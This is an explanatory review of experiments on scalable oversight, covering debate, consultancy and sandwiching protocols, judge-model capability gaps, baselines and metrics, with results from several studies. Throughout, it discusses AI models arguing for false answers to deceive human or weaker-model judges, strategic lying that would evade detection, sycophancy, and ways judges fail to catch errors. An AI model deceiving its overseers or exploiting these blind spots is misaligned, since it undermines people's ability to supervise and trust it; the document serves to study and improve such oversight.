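# Design flaws in human-participant studies of scalable oversight

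## What do these studies test, and what counts as a design flaw?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose abilities on a task exceed those of the supervisor. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both, so training pushes the model towards answers that sound right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. They noted that this made the problem hard to study experimentally, because no system with such broad superiority existed yet.

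Researchers have proposed several ways of helping the supervisor. Two AIs can argue against each other in front of a person, a single AI can act as adviser, or the person can question a model freely. Whether these methods work depends partly on how well people follow an argument, how easily a fluent falsehood persuades them, and when they stop checking. Researchers therefore run experiments in which a human participant, called the judge, must decide which answer to a question is correct. The Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) initially focused on scalable oversight. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using these protocols in production. Researchers therefore can't yet use practical experience to correct misleading experimental results.

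Researchers test oversight methods on questions whose answers they already know, even though the methods are meant for questions that nobody can settle otherwise. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell explained why in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). If developers have an independent source of truth, they can train on it directly and have little need for oversight by debate, but without one, nobody can tell whether the judge was right. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge cannot, then checking whether the truthful side wins. Because AI in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, they also proposed that people play the part of the AIs.

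### The protocols and their origins

Debate came first, in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which describes a zero-sum game for two AIs and a human judge. Both AIs see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the exchange and need not have thought of passports beforehand. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question in any given setting.

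The argument for debate includes an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is a fast algorithm H that looks at a question q. If one AI offers evidence x and H checks it, they can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", a class called NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For example, if Alice misstates how many prime numbers lie below a very large number, Bob can point to the half of the range that contains the error. Alice then has to commit to a count at the midpoint of that half, and they keep halving until the judge has a single number to test. The theorem assumes that the debaters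 play perfectly and the judge never misreads a step. People may not meet these assumptions, so experiments are needed to test whether debate works with them. In most of these experiments, the researcher assigns two experts, human or AI, to argue for opposing answers, one of which is correct.

In consultancy, a single expert talks with the judge and argues for one answer, with no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In their setup, called assigned consultancy, the answer is chosen at random, so the expert defends the correct one half the time. They had in mind a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the model actively argues for falsehoods.

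In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would choose, so it argues for the correct answer as often as it would choose correctly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both open and assigned consultancy, using language models in place of human judges, and credited the open kind to a 2024 proposal by Roger. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the term now has two senses. Roger's protocol includes training the model to be as convincing as it can, whereas Kenton and colleagues used the term for a model that only picks a side and defends it. Human studies have mostly used the second sense. A judge who believes everything the AI claims will score 50% in assigned consultancy and will match the model's own accuracy in open consultancy, which is one reason researchers dispute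 whether the 50% rule makes consultancy a fair baseline for debate.

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a plan for a whole experiment, and any of these protocols can be used within it. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than the non-expert participants but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, including written material, and the experts only check the result at the end. Cotra's example was whether a group of people without clinical training could get only sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed a lot of both research and nonsense. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts.

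### A complete example: the New York University debates of 2023

Two earlier attempts to help judges with human debaters, one with a single turn per debate and one with two, had produced no significant gain in accuracy, as Kenton and colleagues recount. Michael and colleagues used questions from the same source, a reading-comprehension test called QuALITY, and let the debates run longer. They kept only questions about science-fiction stories, which averaged about 27,700 characters, and only those that most readers had got wrong with 45 seconds' access to the story and every reader without a time limit had got right. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, and general knowledge almost never helped because the plots are invented. This kind of gap, where the experts see a source text and the judge does not, is usually called information asymmetry.

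The judge began with a question and two answers, one correct and the other the most tempting wrong answer, and gave each a starting probability. Two debaters, randomly assigned to opposite answers, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotation. These quotations were highlighted, so the judge knew they appeared in the story, but the debater's interpretation of them could still be false. On each turn, the judge revised the probabilities and either ended the session or accepted a small score penalty for another round. In consultancy, the single expert had twice the allowance, so the amount of text per round stayed the same.

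Human experts argued in two of the four conditions, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 argued in the other two. The judges were human in all four. Nineteen participants, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The study collected 413 sessions.

| Who argued | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
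| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

The percentages are judges' accuracies. For comparison, Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5%, the best accuracy attainable given errors and ambiguity in the answer key. They calculated it from debaters' ratings of the official answer after each session. Debaters rated the answer wholly arguable 10% of the time and wrong or probably wrong 3% of the time, and the researchers assumed judges would get arguable questions right half the time.

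The ten-point difference between the human conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the two-point difference between the GPT-4 conditions was not. Later summaries tend to report only the first result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites this study and two others as finding that judges do worse under assigned consultancy than under debate, but in this study that holds only for the human half. The human and GPT-4 results probably differ because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges got the question right in 87% of sessions, more often than when it argued for the correct one (74%).

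Later studies have kept using this design. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models do the arguing about QuALITY stories. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes its consultancy baseline from the 2023 study, but fixes the number of rounds instead of letting the judge choose when to stop.

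### Four quantities

An assisted accuracy of 84% means little by itself. To interpret it, a reader needs the unaided accuracy, which is the share of questions that judges answer correctly with no help; otherwise the judges might have done as well alone. The model's own accuracy matters because judges could simply have copied its answers. And without the ceiling nobody can tell how much room for improvement remained. Assisted accuracy, the result under the method being tested, is the only one of the four that every study is sure to report. (The performance gap recovered, a later refinement, expresses the gain as a fraction of the distance between unaided accuracy and ceiling.)

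Bowman and colleagues reported all four for two tasks, exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU and QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit.

| Study and task | Unaided | Model alone | Assisted | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed QuALITY | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | about 50%, inferred | no model took part | 84% | about 92.5% |

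The entries are less certain than they look. The model's scores come from its best prompting method, and it scored only 57.2% and 59.2% under plain questioning. The 90% ceiling for MMLU is the test makers' guess at how a committee of experts would perform, and no such committee was tested. In the third row, the unaided figure rests on the judges' starting probabilities, which lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. These are a reasonable substitute for unaided accuracy when the story is fictional and the judge has not seen it. They would not be reasonable for a topic people have opinions about, where a separate group of judges would have to answer without help, as in the "naive" condition that Khan and colleagues included. For their reading tasks, Kenton and colleagues had the same judge models answer both with and without the article, which gives a floor and an approximate ceiling for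 the same judge.

### Flaws in the plan

A planning-stage flaw is a defect that a reader can see in the protocol before anyone collects data and that no later analysis can fully repair. A mistake in the statistical code does not qualify, because researchers can fix the code and rerun it.

Recruitment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) illustrates such a defect. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and 68 of them judged consultancies about COVID-19 claims. The researchers then picked 51 of these judges for the debate phase, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and reasoned clearly. Higher accuracy in the debates could therefore come from the method or from the selection of better judges. An analyst can partly correct for the selection by looking only at the 51 people who did both. But all 51 did debate second,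 after practising on consultancies, so the data cannot separate the effect of debate from the effect of practice. Planning for half the judges to start with debate would have separated the two with little extra effort. The New York University study has a milder version of the same problem. Its researchers began collecting debates in February 2023, devised the consultancy baseline only in June and added GPT-4 in July, while the set of debaters changed. They acknowledge this and offer partial controls.

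Irving and Askell built a prototype game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. In informal play the honest player usually won. But a judge could also ask both players to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for the honest player and hard for a human liar. They could not tell whether the honest player was winning for a reason that would also apply to AI debaters, and they held off from a full experiment until the design was better. Their criteria for choosing a task amount to an early planning checklist. Among other things, the researchers must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check some facts.

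Some planning-stage flaws hide a real effect. If unaided judges already answer 90% of the questions correctly and the ceiling is 93%, even a perfect method can add only three percentage points, which a study of ordinary size will probably fail to detect. Other flaws produce a false effect. In open conversation with a model, participants can answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. They can then beat both their own unaided score and the model's without catching any of its errors. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the MMLU gain reported by Bowman and colleagues. They reanalysed the data and found that assisted participants were significantly less likely to be right on questions where the conversation went beyond one turn. This evidence is only suggestive, since harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations.

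The direction of the error can depend on which comparison a reader makes. GPT-4 lied clumsily in 2023, which raised judges' accuracy in consultancy. This made relying on a single AI adviser look safer than it would be with a skilled deceiver, and it may also have hidden an advantage that debate would have over consultancy in that case.

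## Is the gap between judge and model large enough to test oversight?

An experiment can detect a benefit from oversight only if judges working alone get many questions wrong that they could get right with help. The model must also do better than the judges, or they have little reason to consult it. A task can fail these conditions without the average scores showing it, as happened in the best-known experiment in the field.

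### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

Bowman and colleagues wanted to show that suitable tasks already existed. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered MMLU questions, which come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other five answered QuALITY questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the five-minute limit forced participants to rely on the model to find what they needed.

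The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Participants could question it however they liked and reset the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim. They answered 100 questions with its help and then a separate 100 without it. The interface revealed the correct answer after each question, which no real supervisor would have, but participants seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

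On average, people working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone on both tasks, and they outscored unaided participants by far more (see the earlier table).

These averages leave out two of the ten participants. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both well above the model. Bowman and colleagues removed them because the design assumes that participants lack something the model can supply, and they acknowledged that this created a selection effect. If they had kept everyone, average unaided accuracy would have been about 63% on MMLU, only three points below the model, and 57% on QuALITY. Even the four remaining MMLU participants matched the model's best score of 66.0% without help when the researchers combined their answers in a confidence-weighted vote. The MMLU gap was therefore narrow, and its size depended on whom Surge recruited.

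Participants also became more confident than their accuracy justified. With the model's help, average confidence on MMLU rose by 26 points and accuracy by 18. The four participants' combined answer was wrong 19% of the time when it carried the maximum confidence of 99%. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

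### Did the participants check the model's answers?

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and counted how many messages participants sent. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong (p = 0.013). Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest when participants asked the model nothing. Bowman's team had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model. The extended version of the reanalysis reports a larger difference in that data, with 3.61 messages on questions participants got right and 5.80 on questions they got wrong.

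The pattern did not appear on QuALITY. Participants sent 4.53 messages before correct answers and 4.54 before wrong ones, and the repeat experiment found no significant difference either.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that the MMLU pattern reflects the know-or-defer strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest without checking them. They argue that this strategy would have been useless on QuALITY, because nobody could know the plot of a story they hadn't read, and that this probably explains the different result.

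The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, for three reasons. Hard questions lead to longer conversations. The 399 MMLU conversations came from only four people, so the p-values overstate the evidence. And someone who only deferred would ask once and stop, but these participants sent four or five messages on average and described cross-examining the model. The arithmetic of deferring supports the explanation better.

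### How deferring can beat both the judge and the model

Suppose judges know the answers to a share k of the questions and recognise which ones they know. On the rest they accept the model's answer, which is right with probability m. Their accuracy is then

A = k + (1 − k)m.

Subtracting m gives their advantage over the model, k(1 − m), which is positive whenever judges know something and the model makes some mistakes. Judges working alone would have to guess on the questions they don't know. If a guess is right with probability g, their unaided accuracy is k + (1 − k)g, so the model's help adds (1 − k)(m − g). This is positive whenever the model does better than guessing. Judges and model together therefore do better than either alone, even though nobody has examined the model's claims and every mistake it makes on questions the judges can't answer goes uncorrected.

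If k = 0.30 and the model is right 75% of the time, assisted judges score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%, which is 7.5 points better than the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, they score 96.5%, only 1.5 points better. A careless reader might credit the oversight method for the 14-point rise in assisted accuracy, but the judges' contribution has shrunk by four-fifths. That contribution approaches zero as the model's accuracy, m, approaches 1. It also approaches zero as k approaches 0, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for.

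Bowman and colleagues did not measure k, but their averages allow a rough estimate. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so an unaided accuracy of 57.2% on MMLU implies that participants knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% under plain questioning. If participants deferred to it on every question they couldn't answer, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that assisted participants achieved. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0% with the model's plain score and 77.3% with its best score, against an observed 76.8%. This fairly good fit is in tension with Recchia and colleagues' view that the strategy was no use on QuALITY. Participants may have found some answers by skimming.

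A good fit does not prove that participants deferred. Questions that are hard for people are probably hard for the model as well. If so, the model was right less often than average on the questions people deferred on, and they must have done some real checking to reach these scores. QuALITY participants said they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, which plausibly worked as a check. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it did not record which answers people knew beforehand.

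Checking can also lower accuracy. Suppose a question has two options, the judge doesn't know the answer, and the model is right with probability m. The judge rejects the model's answer with probability c when it is wrong and f when it is right. The judge's accuracy is then m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c, which exceeds m only if c/f is greater than m/(1 − m). If the model is right 75% of the time, judges must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 95%, they must be more than 19 times as likely.

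This may be why teams of people and AI so often disappoint. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), as summarised by Recchia and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 by themselves showed no overall effect. The combination usually beat both parties when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A sandwiching study deliberately uses a model that is better than the judge, so it starts from the less favourable position. Recchia and colleagues were in that position when they used questions that participants could barely answer above chance, and assisted participants scored 71% while the model alone scored 75%.

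### How much of the gap did judges recover?

Researchers who want to compare studies with different gaps can use the performance gap recovered:

(assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (ceiling − unaided accuracy).

In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges recovered 80% of the gap between the unaided accuracy of 50% and the ceiling of 92.5% ((84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50)). In human consultancy, they recovered 56% (24 / 42.5). With GPT-4 arguing, judges recovered 66% of the gap in debate and 71% in consultancy.

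The ratio does not show how judges closed the gap. On MMLU, participants in Bowman and colleagues' study recovered 55% of the gap, and the know-or-defer calculation predicts that they would have recovered 56% without any checking. On QuALITY, a participant who copied the model's best answer on every question would have recovered 41%.

It also becomes unstable when the gap is small. The table compares the New York University debates with a hypothetical study in which unaided judges score 88%, assisted judges score 90%, and the ceiling is 93%.

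| Change to one input | Gap of 42.5 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| Assisted accuracy 2 points lower | 75% | 0% |
| Unaided accuracy 2 points higher | 79% | 0% |
| Ceiling 2 points lower | 84% | 67% |

Errors of two percentage points are normal. If each accuracy rests on 200 independent judgments and the ceiling is known exactly, the 95% margin of error on the ratio is about 12 percentage points for the wide gap and about 100 for the narrow one. The narrow-gap figure understates the uncertainty, since the denominator could be close to zero. In practice the ceiling is also uncertain, and moving it by two points could make the same hypothetical method look mediocre or quite good. When the gap is this small, researchers should report the accuracies and leave out the ratio. A larger sample would help, but changing the task to widen the gap would cost less.

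### Ways of making a gap

Hiding a text from the judge gives the researcher the most control. If the story is fictional, know-or-defer can't help the judge much, because k is close to zero. But the debaters then supply evidence that the judge could not otherwise see, as well as arguments. In the New York University study, the debaters could together reveal about 1.8% of an average story in each round, and Michael and colleagues penalised long debates partly because an endless one could reveal the whole story. An accurate verdict might therefore come mostly from a well-chosen quotation rather than from the debate around it.

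Time limits leave the text visible but prevent the judge from reading it all. The judge has the skill to answer and lacks only the time. The limit affects people very differently. For example, one QuALITY participant scored 89% in five minutes per story. Reading the arguments also takes time that the judge could have spent on the text.

The two early debate experiments that found no significant gain, both by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, used this kind of design. Their results don't show that time limits make debate useless. The later New York University study got a better result when it hid the text completely, but it also allowed more rounds and recruited competitive debaters, and any of these changes could explain the difference. Bowman and colleagues found a large gain under a similar time limit, using open conversation instead of debate.

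Specialist questions come closest to the real problem, because the judge lacks knowledge or training that a few quotations can't supply. They are also harder to control, because some participants will know some answers and the researcher needs experts to confirm the answer key. A search engine can also close the gap. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, ten people with web access but no AI scored 73% on law, surgery and constructed-language questions, about the same as participants who had the model's answers.

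Researchers can also choose a weaker judge. This is easy with AI judges, because researchers can pair a large model with a smaller one and vary the gap between them. Whether AI judges can stand in for people is a separate question. These pairings have provided most of the evidence on whether results obtained by hiding text from the judge also hold when the judge lacks skill.

### Results from hidden text may not carry over

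Kenton and colleagues ran the same protocols on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters saw an article that the judge did not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the debaters and judge saw the same material, so any gap between them came from ability. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 generated the arguments, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

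When the judges couldn't see the article, three of the four were more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. But all four did best when they read the article, which helped even a weak judge more than a debate between two stronger models did.

Without a hidden article, most of the advantage over answering alone disappeared. On the text-only tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered the accuracy of Gemini Pro 1.5, though Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the debaters' model, so that test had no gap between judge and debaters. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate had a small benefit or none for the two judges that best represented weaker supervisors. They suspect that this is partly because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates. If so, human judges might do better. Testing only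 the hidden-article tasks would have given a much more favourable view of debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, obtained more encouraging results without hiding anything. One model proposes a solution, and a second copy acts as critic and may agree or disagree. A weaker judge, which sees the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this debate with open consultancy, which has no critic, on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

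| Task | Stronger model and judge | Problems solved alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
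| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |

When the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which they regard as the safer estimate.

The gap in solving ability did not predict where debate helped. Debate helped with a gap of 8.5 points between the two larger Qwen models, but not with a gap of 13.2 points between the smaller ones. Elasky and colleagues found that the results instead tracked how much better the critic was than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge or better by less than one point, so it had nothing useful to add. In the other three, judges who saw the critic's opinion came within three points of the critic's own score.

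How judges treated the critic also mattered. Elasky and colleagues checked whether judges who reached correct verdicts had worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairings, they usually had. But the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in only 16–31% with one, because it had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data can't show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

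Elasky's findings do not really contradict those of Kenton and colleagues. In Kenton's debates, one side had to defend a wrong answer, whereas Elasky's critic could give its actual assessment. The baselines also differ. Kenton found little or no gain over a judge working alone, while Elasky found larger gains over a judge who had heard a one-sided defence. Neither study supports assuming that a method that works when text is hidden from the judge will work equally well when the judge lacks skill.

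### When the gap is too wide

A researcher who worries about small gaps may overcorrect and choose questions so hard that the judges cannot follow the arguments. The judges then score the same with or without the oversight method. This shows only that these judges could not use the method, but it can be mistaken for evidence that oversight fails. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate when the article was hidden, and it did worse with debate than alone on text-only tasks that had no article. Kenton and colleagues concluded that they probably could not learn much from such a weak judge.

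A low unaided score does not by itself mean the gap is too wide. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it benefited as much as judges that were much closer in ability to their debaters. It usually could not find the rule behind a puzzle, but it could test a proposed rule against the grids provided. The judge needs to be able to check the specific claim that decides the argument. If a debate about surgery depends on whether a drug is safe for a patient with kidney disease, and the judge has no way of finding out, more rounds will not help, even if one debater is honest.

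### Pilot measurements that would reject a task

A small pilot can detect most of these problems before the main study. It should first measure the unaided accuracy of people from the same source as the eventual judges. The researcher should look at individual scores as well as the average. If one person in five beats the model, as happened in both of Bowman and colleagues' groups, the researcher can find harder questions or use a separate test to screen out high scorers before the study starts. Removing them afterwards gives readers reason to suspect that the result depended on their exclusion.

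The next measurement is the ceiling, which is the accuracy of qualified people who answer the same questions with full access to the material. The required gap between unaided accuracy and this ceiling depends on the smallest effect the study can detect. If the study can detect a difference of eight points, and a good method might recover 40% of the gap, the gap must be at least 8 / 0.40 = 20 points. A task with 75% unaided accuracy and a 90% ceiling has a gap of 15 points, which is too small.

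The pilot should also show whether there are enough model errors to catch. Judges should state an answer and a confidence before they see any AI output, which gives a direct estimate of k. If the model errs equally often on the questions judges know and the ones they don't, it will make N(1 − k)(1 − m) errors on questions judges don't already know the answer to. With 100 questions and k = 0.30, that is 17 or 18 errors for a model that is right 75% of the time, and three or four for one that is right 95% of the time. Three or four questions are too few to measure error-catching, so the researcher would have to add questions that the model gets wrong or find a harder task.

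If the design hides a text from judges, some pilot judges should receive the debaters' quotations without the arguments. If they do as well as judges who read the whole debate, the task measures how well debaters select evidence, and a good result would be little help in understanding gaps in skill.

To find out whether the gap is too wide, the researcher can ask judges to assess each claim the answers depend on, giving them a clear, expert-written explanation of the evidence on both sides. If judges still perform near chance, live debaters are unlikely to do better, and the task needs easier steps or better-prepared judges. For designs with a critic, Elasky and colleagues propose a check before deployment that would work equally well in a pilot and requires no debates. The critic and the unaided judge each label the same answers as correct or incorrect. If the critic is no more accurate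 than the judge, its opinion won't help the judge.

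## What should the oversight method be compared with?

In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read an AI's answers and then researched them on the web were 74% accurate. Whether that is a gain depends on the comparison. It is 24 points above the 50% expected from guessing, about the same as the 73% scored by the ten people mentioned earlier, who had the web and no AI, and slightly below the 75% that anyone would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

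### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What the judge gets | What a gain over it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question, with the usual time and tools | The AI's information, its arguments or both were useful |
| Simple deference | Nothing, since the AI's answer stands | The judge added something to the AI |
| Assigned consultancy | One expert, right half the time | The method protects better against an expert who often lies |
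| Open consultancy | One AI defending its own answer | The method is better than ordinary use of the AI |
| Both sides, no rebuttal | One argument for each answer | The exchange adds something to the arguments |

A gain over unaided judges is the easiest to get and the hardest to interpret. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that unaided judges have less information as well as less assistance, most obviously when the design hides a text from them. The unaided group also needs the same tools as the assisted group. If only the assisted judges can search the web, the researcher can't tell how much of the gain came from the search engine.

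Researchers can measure how well simple deference performs without any participants. They only need to know how often the AI is right on the study's questions, so they have little excuse for leaving the figure out.

The last row of the table matters most for debate, and researchers often omit it. When Kenton and colleagues cut their debates and consultancies from three rounds to one, judges' accuracy did not change significantly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no significant effect of the number of turns. Both studies used AI judges. Recchia and colleagues report that Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave judges two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and that this was their strongest baseline. Much of debate's advantage over a single adviser may therefore come from letting judges hear both sides, and little of it from the rebuttals. But the questions may have been too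 easy for rebuttals to matter, since the theory behind debate predicts that extra rounds help only on more complex problems.

### The case for an even split

Most of the disagreement concerns the two kinds of consultancy. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant's answer at random so that judges would start from even odds, as they do in debate. A judge who always trusts the consultant is then right half the time, so any higher accuracy must come from something else, ideally the judge's own assessment of the argument. Random assignment also produces as many wrong answers as right ones, so the study can measure how judges respond to each with equal precision.

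Their other reason was to represent the worst case of training on human ratings. Michael and colleagues point to early signs of it in sycophancy, models' tendency to repeat a user's opinions back to them. An expert told to argue for a falsehood shows what raters would face if the problem became severe.

A researcher who had run consultancy experiments gave another defence of assigned consultancy in a reply to Roger (2024), *Open consultancy*, a post that proposed replacing that method. If an ordinary model is right 90% of the time, the researcher argued, a judge in open consultancy can score 90% by deferring to the model, without supervising anything. A judge can't do this in a debate that starts from even odds, so comparing the two would confuse the value of supervision with the value of the model's existing accuracy. The researcher thought open consultancy should instead be compared with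 a debate in which the AI also chooses its side, and did not expect anyone to use assigned consultancy to answer real questions.

### The case against it

Real models are usually right, and their users know it, so supervisors may stop checking. Assigned consultancy removes this danger from the experiment, because judges who are told that the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time have good reason to be suspicious. If they perform well, that is weak evidence that a judge would do so after seeing a model give 50 correct answers in a row.

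The comparison between debate and assigned consultancy is also lopsided. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that a win for debate just shows that people do better when they always hear both sides than when, half the time, they hear only the wrong one. They think this is worth knowing but of little use for finding the best method.

The claim that assigned consultancy represents a worst case is also weaker than it looks. A consultant assigned to lie at random has to defend some hopeless answers, while a strategic liar would lie only where it expected to succeed. Even honest mistakes seem to be harder to catch than assigned ones. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on questions where the consultant model would itself have chosen the wrong answer than they were with consultants assigned to wrong answers at random. The researchers suspect that the model makes its own mistakes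 on harder questions. If so, assigned consultancy exaggerates how often an adviser is wrong and understates how hard each wrong answer is to detect.

Open consultancy has the opposite weakness. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. OpenTrust would therefore be more accurate than most oversight methods, even though it involves no oversight and would fail if a model deceived the judge.

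They propose to measure how much better an AI does by telling the truth. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_F the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that. The agent score difference is

log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the agent score difference is about 0.29. Under assigned consultancy, the judge would give the correct answer an average probability of 60%. Open consultancy with a model that is right 90% of the time would raise that average to 76%, although the judge is no more skilled and the agent score difference is the same. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero, as it should be for a judge who can't tell lies from truth.

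In a small trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, with 100 questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than both leaving the judge alone and showing it a single argument with no chance to ask questions. The researchers suggest that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, but they did not test people. The measure also depends on the AI lying competently on request, because an AI that lies badly lowers p_F and makes any protocol look safe.

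### Letting the AI choose its side

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would choose and a second debater opposes it. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions about an article hidden from the judge and 84% of the other text questions. Judges in open consultancy were about as convinced by the model's wrong choices as by its right ones. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate did slightly worse when the model was right and much better when it was wrong.

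Because the model was usually right, this trade-off did not raise overall accuracy. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. A study that reported only overall accuracy would not have shown debate's main advantage.

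Roger wants a more demanding baseline than this. In his version, developers train the consultant to choose whichever side it can make more convincing, using the judge's rating as the reward. A fully trained consultant then argues for the correct answer whenever the best case for it is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, even if the consultant would prefer to deceive. Users take the side it picks as the final answer and don't need the judge's verdict on that question.

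His first example shows how this could beat debate. Suppose the case for the truth is slightly more convincing on average, but judges react erratically to individual arguments. In a single debate, this noise outweighs the small difference, so the verdict is close to random. Training a consultant in effect averages over thousands of these verdicts, so a consultant that can't predict the noise does best by always choosing the side that is more convincing on average, which is the truth.

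The example assumes that putting two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either is, which Roger himself calls somewhat unrealistic. Khan, the first author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected that this assumption removes the point of debate. An AI can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who reads only one may accept it. A judge who sees both can accept only one. If falsehoods are more convincing in some field, a trained consultant will also be systematically wrong, while assigned consultancy would be right half the time. Roger conceded that debate would probably do better with very capable AIs, but said only experiments could show when the interaction between arguments starts to matter. He gave a 70% chance that his trained version would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on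 QuALITY.

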